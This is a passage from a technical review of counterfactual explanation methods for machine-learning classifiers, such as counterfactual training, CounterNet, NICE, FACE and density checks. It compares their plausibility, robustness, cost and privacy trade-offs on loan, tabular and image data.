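Some features, such as age, are fixed or can change in only one direction. The search during training does not change fixed features, so the counterfactual may differ from the real record in age. The contrast term would then penalise a difference that no applicant could remove.

Altmeyer and colleagues therefore set a feature's value in the real record equal to its value in the counterfactual whenever the person could not change the feature in that direction. The difference is then zero, so the contrast term no longer adjusts that feature's weight. They prove that this makes a linear classifier less sensitive to the protected feature relative to the others, if the features are normally distributed and independent within each class, with the same variances in every class. The loan data would violate the independence condition. Protecting age also doesn't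 stop the classifier from using features that stand in for it, such as years of employment.

### Results on nine datasets

Altmeyer and colleagues compared counterfactual training with ordinary training on four artificial datasets, four real tabular datasets and MNIST. They used small networks and generated counterfactuals with ECCCo during both training and testing. Their main measure of implausibility is the average distance from the counterfactuals to real records of the target class. Their second measure, the maximum mean discrepancy, compares the counterfactuals as a group with the real records. A minus sign means the result got worse, and "n.s." means the difference was not statistically significant.

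| Dataset | Fall in implausibility, main measure | Fall in implausibility, group measure | Fall in distance with protected features | Valid: ordinary → counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separable clusters | 26.3% | 51.3% | 16.4% | 100% → 100% |
| Circles | 58.9% | 93.8% | 43.0% | 51% → 100% |
| Moons | 19.6% | 8.0% (n.s.) | 5.2% | 100% → 100% |
| Overlapping clusters | −1.9% (n.s.) | −27.7% (n.s.) | 40.9% | 98% → 86% |
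| *Adult* | 0.2% (n.s.) | 34.4% | 4.0% (n.s.) | 99% → 68% |
| *California Housing* | 10.7% | 63.1% | 44.2% | 100% → 100% |
| Credit card defaults | 10.1% | 50.4% | −18.2% | 100% → 72% |
| *Give Me Some Credit* | 10.7% | 24.8% | 66.0% | 100% → 94% |
| MNIST | 6.4% | −70.3% (n.s.) | −35.1% | 100% → 100% |
| Average | 15.6% | 25.3% | 18.5% | 94% → 91% |

The paper's headline figure, a reduction in implausibility of up to 90 per cent, comes from the artificial circles. On three of the four real tables, the main measure fell by about 10 per cent, which may understate the gain. This measure can't fall to zero, because even a perfectly typical record is some distance from the average record of its class. The group measure, which can fall to zero, fell by 25 to 63 per cent on the four real tables.

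On *Adult*, the main measure hardly changed. Altmeyer and colleagues suggest that the many categorical features kept searches from finishing, which left the classifier few counterfactuals to learn from. The averages also include only valid counterfactuals, and about three in ten searches on *Adult* and the credit card data failed after counterfactual training, so the comparison may leave out the hardest cases. Altmeyer and colleagues note that longer searches would succeed more often.

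When features were protected, the distance to a counterfactual fell by about 18 per cent on average, but it rose on the credit card data and MNIST. Protecting age does not clearly explain these results. On *Give Me Some Credit*, where the distance fell most, the classifier became more sensitive to age (0.71, up from 0.16). On the credit card data, its sensitivity to age fell to zero, yet the distance rose. When no features were protected, the distance rose by 1.7 per cent on average.

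Of the two new terms in the loss, the contrast term had the larger effect on plausibility, while the adversarial term helped most on *Adult* and MNIST. The full loss also gave the most consistent protection against attacks.

### A generator inside the training loop

Altmeyer and colleagues also tried Wachter's search and REVISE in place of ECCCo during training. On the artificial datasets, REVISE usually gave the worst results and often made counterfactuals less plausible than ordinary training did.

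The contrast term is useful only if a counterfactual shows what the classifier has learned wrongly. REVISE's VAE corrects the counterfactual before the classifier can learn from the mistake. In the loan example, the latent search returns (0, 0) whether the classifier's weight on savings is positive or negative. Contrasting that point with the average approved applicant adds a multiple of (0.74, 0.54) to the weights, which corrects the savings weight much less than the plain counterfactual does. The contrast term also raises the energy of (0, 0), an ordinary customer, so the classifier may learn that realistic records are unlikely.

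### What the retraining costs

Counterfactual training adds thousands of searches to every pass through the data. On *Adult*, which has about 26,000 training records, Altmeyer and colleagues ran 5,000 searches per pass. Each search takes up to 30 steps, so a pass can require as many as 150,000 extra gradients. Searches can stop early and run in parallel, so the actual slowdown is smaller. A convolutional network for MNIST took about 15 minutes to train normally and 30 to 45 minutes with counterfactual training.

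Tuning adds to this, because someone has to choose the three new weights, the target probability, the number of searches, their maximum length, and ECCCo's own settings. The results were especially sensitive to λ_reg, and setting it too low often made the counterfactuals less plausible. The largest tuning runs tried 270 combinations for each artificial dataset, which took between 49 minutes and almost four hours on 34 processors.

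Accuracy stayed about the same on most datasets but fell substantially on *Give Me Some Credit*. Altmeyer and colleagues suspect that the ordinary classifier's accuracy there relied on meaningless associations. But those associations held in the test data, so a bank that removed them would probably make more mistakes on similar applicants.

A bank that already has a network may be able to continue training it with this method instead of starting over, since using counterfactual training only for the second half of training still improved the results on the artificial datasets. But the method changes the classifier's weights, so an auditor or customer cannot use it on someone else's model. It also requires a classifier with gradients, which excludes random forests, and each explanation still requires its own search after training.

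### CounterNet trains the predictor and generator together

Guo, Nguyen and Yadav (2021), in *CounterNet*, remove that last search by building an amortised generator into the classifier. An encoder turns the input into a short code. A predictor uses the code to make the decision, and a generator uses the code and the predictor's last internal layer to produce the counterfactual. With ŷ as the predicted probability and y as the true label, the loss for two classes is

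$$\lambda_1 (y - \hat{y}_x)^2 + \lambda_2 \big(\hat{y}_x - (1 - \hat{y}_{x'})\big)^2 + \lambda_3 \lVert x - x' \rVert_2^2$$

The terms stand for accuracy, validity and proximity. Accuracy and validity conflict when x′ is close to x, because the model's predictions for the two are nearly the same, and the accuracy term pushes the prediction for x towards the true label while the validity term pushes the prediction for x′ away from it. CounterNet therefore updates the weights twice for each batch, once for accuracy and once for the other two terms. In an ablation on *Adult*, using a single update for all three terms made the validity loss much worse.

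On six tabular datasets, CounterNet's accuracy was within 1.4 percentage points of a separately trained predictor's. At least 98.7 per cent of its counterfactuals were valid on every dataset. Each took at most 1.4 milliseconds, compared with one to two seconds for Wachter's search, which reached the target class for only 76 per cent of the records on *Adult*. However, CounterNet explained its own predictor, while the competing methods had to explain the separate one. CounterNet's second update also adjusts its predictor, so validity can improve because the predictor has learned to assign the generator's outputs to the target class.

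The loss does not reward plausibility, and Guo and colleagues did not measure it. In their example from *Adult*, the suggested way for a person with a high-school education to earn more than $50,000 is to get a doctorate and cut the working week from 48 hours to 33.5. Counterfactual training at least compares such a record with those of real high earners.

Guo and colleagues suggest that CounterNet could also explain somebody else's classifier if its predictor learned to imitate that classifier. The predictor would then be a second model, so each counterfactual would need to be checked against the original classifier.

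## Taking counterfactuals from real records and existing image evidence

A bank can find counterfactuals in its records of real past applicants, without retraining its classifier or fitting a generator. Any past applicant whom the classifier would approve is a valid counterfactual. Finding one requires only the classifier's outputs, so the approach also works for random forests.

### The nearest record in the target class

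The bank runs the classifier on its stored records once and keeps those that receive the target class. For each refused applicant, the bank then returns the closest of these records. A k-d tree, an index that splits the records by one feature after another, makes the lookup fast. After retraining the classifier, the bank has to run it on the records again, but it has no second model to refit.

*NICE* (Brughmans, Leyman and Martens, 2021) adds the condition that the classifier must have classified the record correctly. This excludes past applicants whom the classifier would approve but who failed to repay. For a numerical feature, the distance is the difference divided by the feature's range in the data. For a categorical feature, it is 0 if the two values match and 1 if they differ. A different occupation therefore adds as much distance as the gap between the lowest and highest incomes in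 the data, so the nearest record will tend to share the applicant's categories and differ in the numerical features.

A real customer can still be unusual, even though Brughmans and colleagues call a real record plausible by definition. In the loan example, with 1,000 past applicants, the nearest approved one is typically about 0.48 away. The nearest boundary point is 0.45 away and about as unusual. With only 100 past applicants, the typical distance to the nearest approved one is about 0.60. More data therefore brings the answer closer to the plain search's answer rather than to a typical customer.

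Real tables have more features, including some that a person cannot change. If 10,000 approved records are spread evenly over the combinations of five such yes-or-no features, only about 310 match a given applicant on all five. The nearest of those may still be far from the applicant on the other features.

### NICE copies one feature at a time

The nearest record may differ from the applicant in every feature, which makes for a long explanation. NICE shortens it as follows:

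1. Find the nearest correctly classified record in the other class, and list the features in which it differs from the applicant.
2. For each listed feature, copy the record's value into the applicant's data and run the classifier on the result.
3. Keep the version with the highest reward and remove its feature from the list.
4. Stop if the class has changed. Otherwise, repeat from step 2 with the version just kept.

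The search cannot fail, because copying every feature produces the record itself. If 20 features differ, it needs at most 20 + 19 + … + 1 = 210 classifier calls.

Suppose the nearest approved applicant is at (−0.4, −0.9). Copying only the income gives (−0.4, −1), which has a score of 0.2, so NICE stops there and recommends only a higher income. The explanation is shorter, but it no longer describes a real person. The new point's squared Mahalanobis distance from the centre is 2.32, compared with 1.69 for the real applicant.

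The reward comes in three versions. The first is the gain in the classifier's score, which keeps the number of changes low. The second divides that gain by the added distance. The third multiplies the gain by the fall in an autoencoder's reconstruction error, so it requires a fitted autoencoder. It also gives a positive reward to a change that worsens both the score and the reconstruction error, because the product of two negative numbers is positive.

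Brughmans and colleagues tested NICE against six other methods on 40 datasets, with a random forest and a neural network for each. They report that NICE did better overall, but that users have to choose between more plausible counterfactuals and closer or shorter ones.

### FACE follows a path through dense data

A realistic counterfactual can still be out of reach. Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, give the example of a low-skilled mortgage applicant who is told to double their salary, which may be hard without first gaining new skills. Their method looks for a chain of real records that leads from the applicant to an approved customer in small steps:

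1. Treat every training record as a point in a graph. Connect two points if they are at most ε apart and a person could move from one to the other. A rule might forbid a change of sex, for example, or a fall in age.
2. Give each connection a weight that rises with its length and falls with the density of the data around its midpoint.
3. Mark as possible destinations the records to which the classifier gives the target class with a probability of at least t_p, and where the density is at least t_d.
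4. Use Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, to find the destination with the lowest total weight.

With p̂ as the estimated density, the weight in the experiments is

$$w_{ij} = -\log \hat{p}\!\left(\frac{x_i + x_j}{2}\right) \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert$$

FACE can estimate the density with a kernel density estimator, which places a small bump on every record and adds the bumps up. Alternatively, it can connect each record to its k nearest neighbours and infer the density from their distances.

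In the loan example, one step from the applicant to a customer at the nearest boundary point, (−0.6, −1.2), has a weight of 0.76, while one step to the average customer at (0, 0) has a weight of 1.61. FACE would therefore choose the first customer, who is unusual, unless t_p or t_d ruled that customer out. The weights favour dense routes, but here how typical the destination is depends on the thresholds.

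Poyiadzi and colleagues show how FACE's settings affect its results on artificial data with two features. With 2 neighbours per record and a maximum distance of 0.25, FACE found no counterfactual. With 4 neighbours and a distance of 0.35, it found a good one. With 10 neighbours and a distance of 0.80, it found a bad one, presumably because the path could jump across empty regions. On MNIST, it turned a 0 into an 8 through a series of real images. They report no measurements on either dataset and leave tests on real-world data that change over time to later work. In data about people, each record on a path belongs to a different person, so the path does not show that anyone has moved along it.

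The graph needs a lot of memory. According to *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022), the version of FACE in the CARLA library stores a value for every pair of records, so the researchers used only a sample of their data. At four bytes per value, 100,000 records would need 40 gigabytes. *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) avoids the full graph by starting from a known counterfactual and connecting only points that lead towards it through dense regions of the data. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) scores each stretch of the path by its likelihood, but this again requires fitting a model to the data.

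### Showing one customer another customer's record

A bank that returns the nearest record gives one customer's data to another. Removing the name may not help if age, occupation and debts identify the person. Someone could also submit many invented applications and collect a different record each time. FACE reveals several records at once if the bank shows the whole path.

Brughmans and colleagues say that counterfactual explanations in general have the advantage of protecting private data, but the basic version of NICE returns a customer's record unchanged. The other versions usually mix two records, though in the worst case they also copy the customer's whole record. The bank could instead average several nearby records, as Van Looveren and Klaise do in latent space. It would then have to run the classifier on the average, which may fall outside the target class or be unrealistic.

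### Density checks, and when they become a second model

Another option is to search freely and reject or penalise candidates in sparse regions. Local outlier factor compares the density of records around a candidate with the density around its neighbours. An isolation forest splits the data at random values of random features and treats a point as an outlier if only a few splits separate it from the rest. A Gaussian mixture, which LAPACE uses in latent space, can also be fitted directly to the records to estimate the density at any point.

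Tan and colleagues tried replacing the learned density score in their generator, DensityFlow, with simple checks. The table shows how often the seven test classifiers classified the counterfactuals as the target class.

| Dataset | No density check | Distance to 20 nearest neighbours | Local outlier factor | Learned density score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Adult* | 82% | 88% | 89% | 90% |
| Blood donors | 50% | 56% | 70% | 66% |
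| COMPAS | 64% | 65% | 72% | 73% |
| HELOC (home equity loans) | 72% | 68% | 74% | 76% |

Local outlier factor did about as well as the learned score, with differences smaller than the variation between runs, but it needs a neighbour search at every step. DensityFlow remained a trained generator, so the result shows only that a simple check can replace the part that estimates density.

Tan and colleagues also compared DensityFlow with a method that selects among the nearest training records. On HELOC, the selected records were about as plausible as DensityFlow's counterfactuals, with the same isolation forest score and nearly the same local outlier factor (1.07 for the records and 1.04 for DensityFlow). But the records were 1.7 times as far from the original inputs, and fewer of the seven classifiers accepted them.

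A preference for dense regions can also shift counterfactuals towards the majority. Women are only 15 per cent of the high earners in the *Adult* dataset. When Tan and colleagues used DensityFlow to generate counterfactuals for a group that was half women, only 43 per cent of the counterfactuals were women.

A distance to neighbours has no parameters to estimate, and a new record can be used as soon as the bank stores it. Local outlier factor is similar because it computes a density for each stored record and the only setting to choose is the number of neighbours. An isolation forest or a Gaussian mixture has to be fitted and goes out of date when the data drift, so it is an auxiliary model even if fitting takes only seconds.

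*Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (Bobek, Bałec and Nalepa, 2026) takes such a check further. Its method, DANCE, learns a graph of dependencies between features, or takes one from experts, and penalises candidates that violate them. Across 140 datasets, the penalty improved plausibility by about 20 per cent, as measured by agreement with the same graph. The reported run times leave out learning the graph, which Bobek and colleagues say may be computationally demanding. They also recommend updating the graph after the data drift. DANCE has no neural network to train, but building its graph involves much the same work as fitting a generator.

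### Speed and survival after retraining

Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, timed eight methods on 3,093 requests each, using small neural networks and four tabular datasets. They then changed the classifiers in eight ways and checked which counterfactuals stayed valid. The changes included retraining from a new random start, retraining on resampled or added data, switching to a different architecture, and making small random changes to the weights. They made 200 changed versions of each of the five original networks per dataset.

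The last two columns are averages over the four datasets. Failed requests count as failures in the share that stay valid, and the distance is scaled by each feature's median absolute deviation.

| Method | What it does | Mean seconds | Still valid | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-d tree | returns the nearest record | 0.004 | 86% | 1.08 |
| Wachter | follows the gradient to the target class | 0.006 | 60% | 0.59 |
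| BetaRCE | tests candidates on 32 retrained networks | 0.020 | 98% | 1.11 |
| RobX | moves towards a record with stable predictions around it | 0.040 | almost 100% | 1.26 |
| ROAR-LIME | allows for changes to a local linear imitation of the classifier | 0.086 | 85% | 0.86 |
| RNCE | uses candidates that provably withstand small weight changes | 0.262 | 99% | 1.18 |
| RBR | fits Gaussian mixtures near the boundary | 1.754 | 75% | 0.61 |
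| APΔS | tests candidates on random small weight changes | 3.909 | 81% | 0.39 |

At these speeds, all 3,093 requests take about 11 seconds with the k-d tree and 3.4 hours with APΔS. The times exclude earlier work, such as training BetaRCE's 32 networks, but include the time RNCE takes to build its candidate set during the first request for each network. Half of RNCE's requests took less than a thousandth of a second. The study didn't test a VAE, GAN or diffusion model, so it can't show how much time a bank saves by avoiding one.

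The nearest record survived far more often than the result of Wachter's search, although neither method aims for robustness, and it was nearly twice as far from the original input on average. Distance alone does not explain survival, because BetaRCE's counterfactuals were about as far away and survived more often. RobX tests a candidate's stability by adding small random changes to it and checking that the probability of the target class is high on average and varies little. Real records combined with this test achieved near-perfect survival without a fitted model of the data.

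Survival also depends on how the classifier changes. On breast cancer data, 94 per cent of APΔS's counterfactuals survived small changes to the weights, but only 11 per cent survived retraining from a new random start. The small weight changes altered about 1 per cent of the classifier's predictions, while retraining altered 4.6 per cent. The study did not measure plausibility or test the effect of drift.

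The earlier *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2020) also found a tradeoff between keeping changes small and keeping counterfactuals valid under a different classifier of similar accuracy. It compared C-CHVAE, which stays in regions well supported by data, with two methods that look for the smallest change. C-CHVAE's counterfactuals remained valid more often in almost every test on two credit datasets, but they required larger changes. On *Give Me Some Credit*, people correctly classified as creditworthy mostly paid on time, and so did C-CHVAE's counterfactuals. One of the other methods often kept the change small by leaving late payments unchanged.

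Pawelczyk and colleagues also give a proof that, with a perfect generator, the well-supported counterfactual is at most twice as far away as the nearest one. This bound doesn't hold for every classifier. In the loan example, the decoder that produces only points with equal income and savings reproduces the applicant exactly, but its counterfactual is 1.41 away and the nearest one is 0.45 away. The bound does hold if the generator replaces each input with its closest output before classification.

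### Replacing patches of an image

For images, a whole real photograph of the target class is rarely a helpful counterfactual, because everything in it differs from the original. Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, therefore copy only parts of one. Their method takes a photograph that the classifier assigns to the target class and looks for a region of it to paste over a region of the original, so that the classifier's output moves towards that class. People learning to tell bird species apart did better when they saw these explanations along with ordinary training examples.

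The method could combine real patches into an unrealistic image, for example by pasting a wing over a head. *Making Heads or Tails* (Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) therefore requires the replaced region and its replacement to show the same part of the object. It also takes patches from several photographs of the target class, which reduces the number of replacements needed. Its explanations matched parts 27 per cent more consistently than those of a competing method and took about a tenth of the time.

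### Using evidence from the classifier

*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* transfers pixel values instead of patches. Its purpose is to audit classifiers that look for disease, for instance to find out what would have made one detect a tumour that it missed. The preparation relies on ReX, a program that covers parts of an image and reruns the classifier to find a minimal set of pixels that is enough for the current decision. The method works as follows:

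1. Run ReX in advance on every reference image that the classifier labels as diseased, and store the pixels it finds.
2. For an image labelled healthy, find the most similar diseased image and look up its stored pixels.
3. Place a small rectangle on the healthy image, either where the stored pixels are centred or where a clinician chooses.
4. Move each pixel inside the rectangle step by step towards the closest of the stored values, and rerun the classifier after each step.
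5. If the decision does not change within a set distance, try a larger rectangle. Return nothing if none of them works.

This requires no training, and the same image always gives the same result. But ReX needs many classifier calls for each reference image, and retraining the classifier makes the stored pixels out of date. The method also transfers only the brightness or colour of the pixels, not their arrangement, so the result need not look like a tumour. The researchers accept this because they want to know what the classifier responds to, even if that is medically meaningless.

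In tests on 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions, the method changed the decision for 85 per cent of the scans and 67 per cent of the photographs while keeping the images similar to the originals. These results used stored pixels that were both sufficient and necessary for the diagnosis. With changes this small, the method succeeded more often than a GAN or a diffusion model. On the skin photographs, both generators succeeded more often when larger changes were allowed. The GAN's outputs were very similar to one another, possibly because the datasets were small (the scans came from 110 patients).

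Methods score well in this comparison if they flip the decision with small changes. An adversarial attack can also do this, but the study did not include one in the comparison. Limiting the changes to one place and to pixel values from diseased images makes them easier to interpret, but does not prove that they are meaningful. The researchers have not yet tested whether clinicians find them useful.

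The choice of reference image is another weak point, because the method compares images pixel by pixel with the Euclidean distance. Suppose a black image contains a white line 20 pixels long and one pixel wide. Moving the line sideways by one pixel changes 40 pixels, while erasing it changes only 20, so the blank image counts as the closer match. The nearest medical scan may therefore be similar in position and brightness rather than anatomy. LPIPS handles such shifts better, but the researchers rejected it for the search because it relies on a trained neural network and they wanted every step to be transparent.
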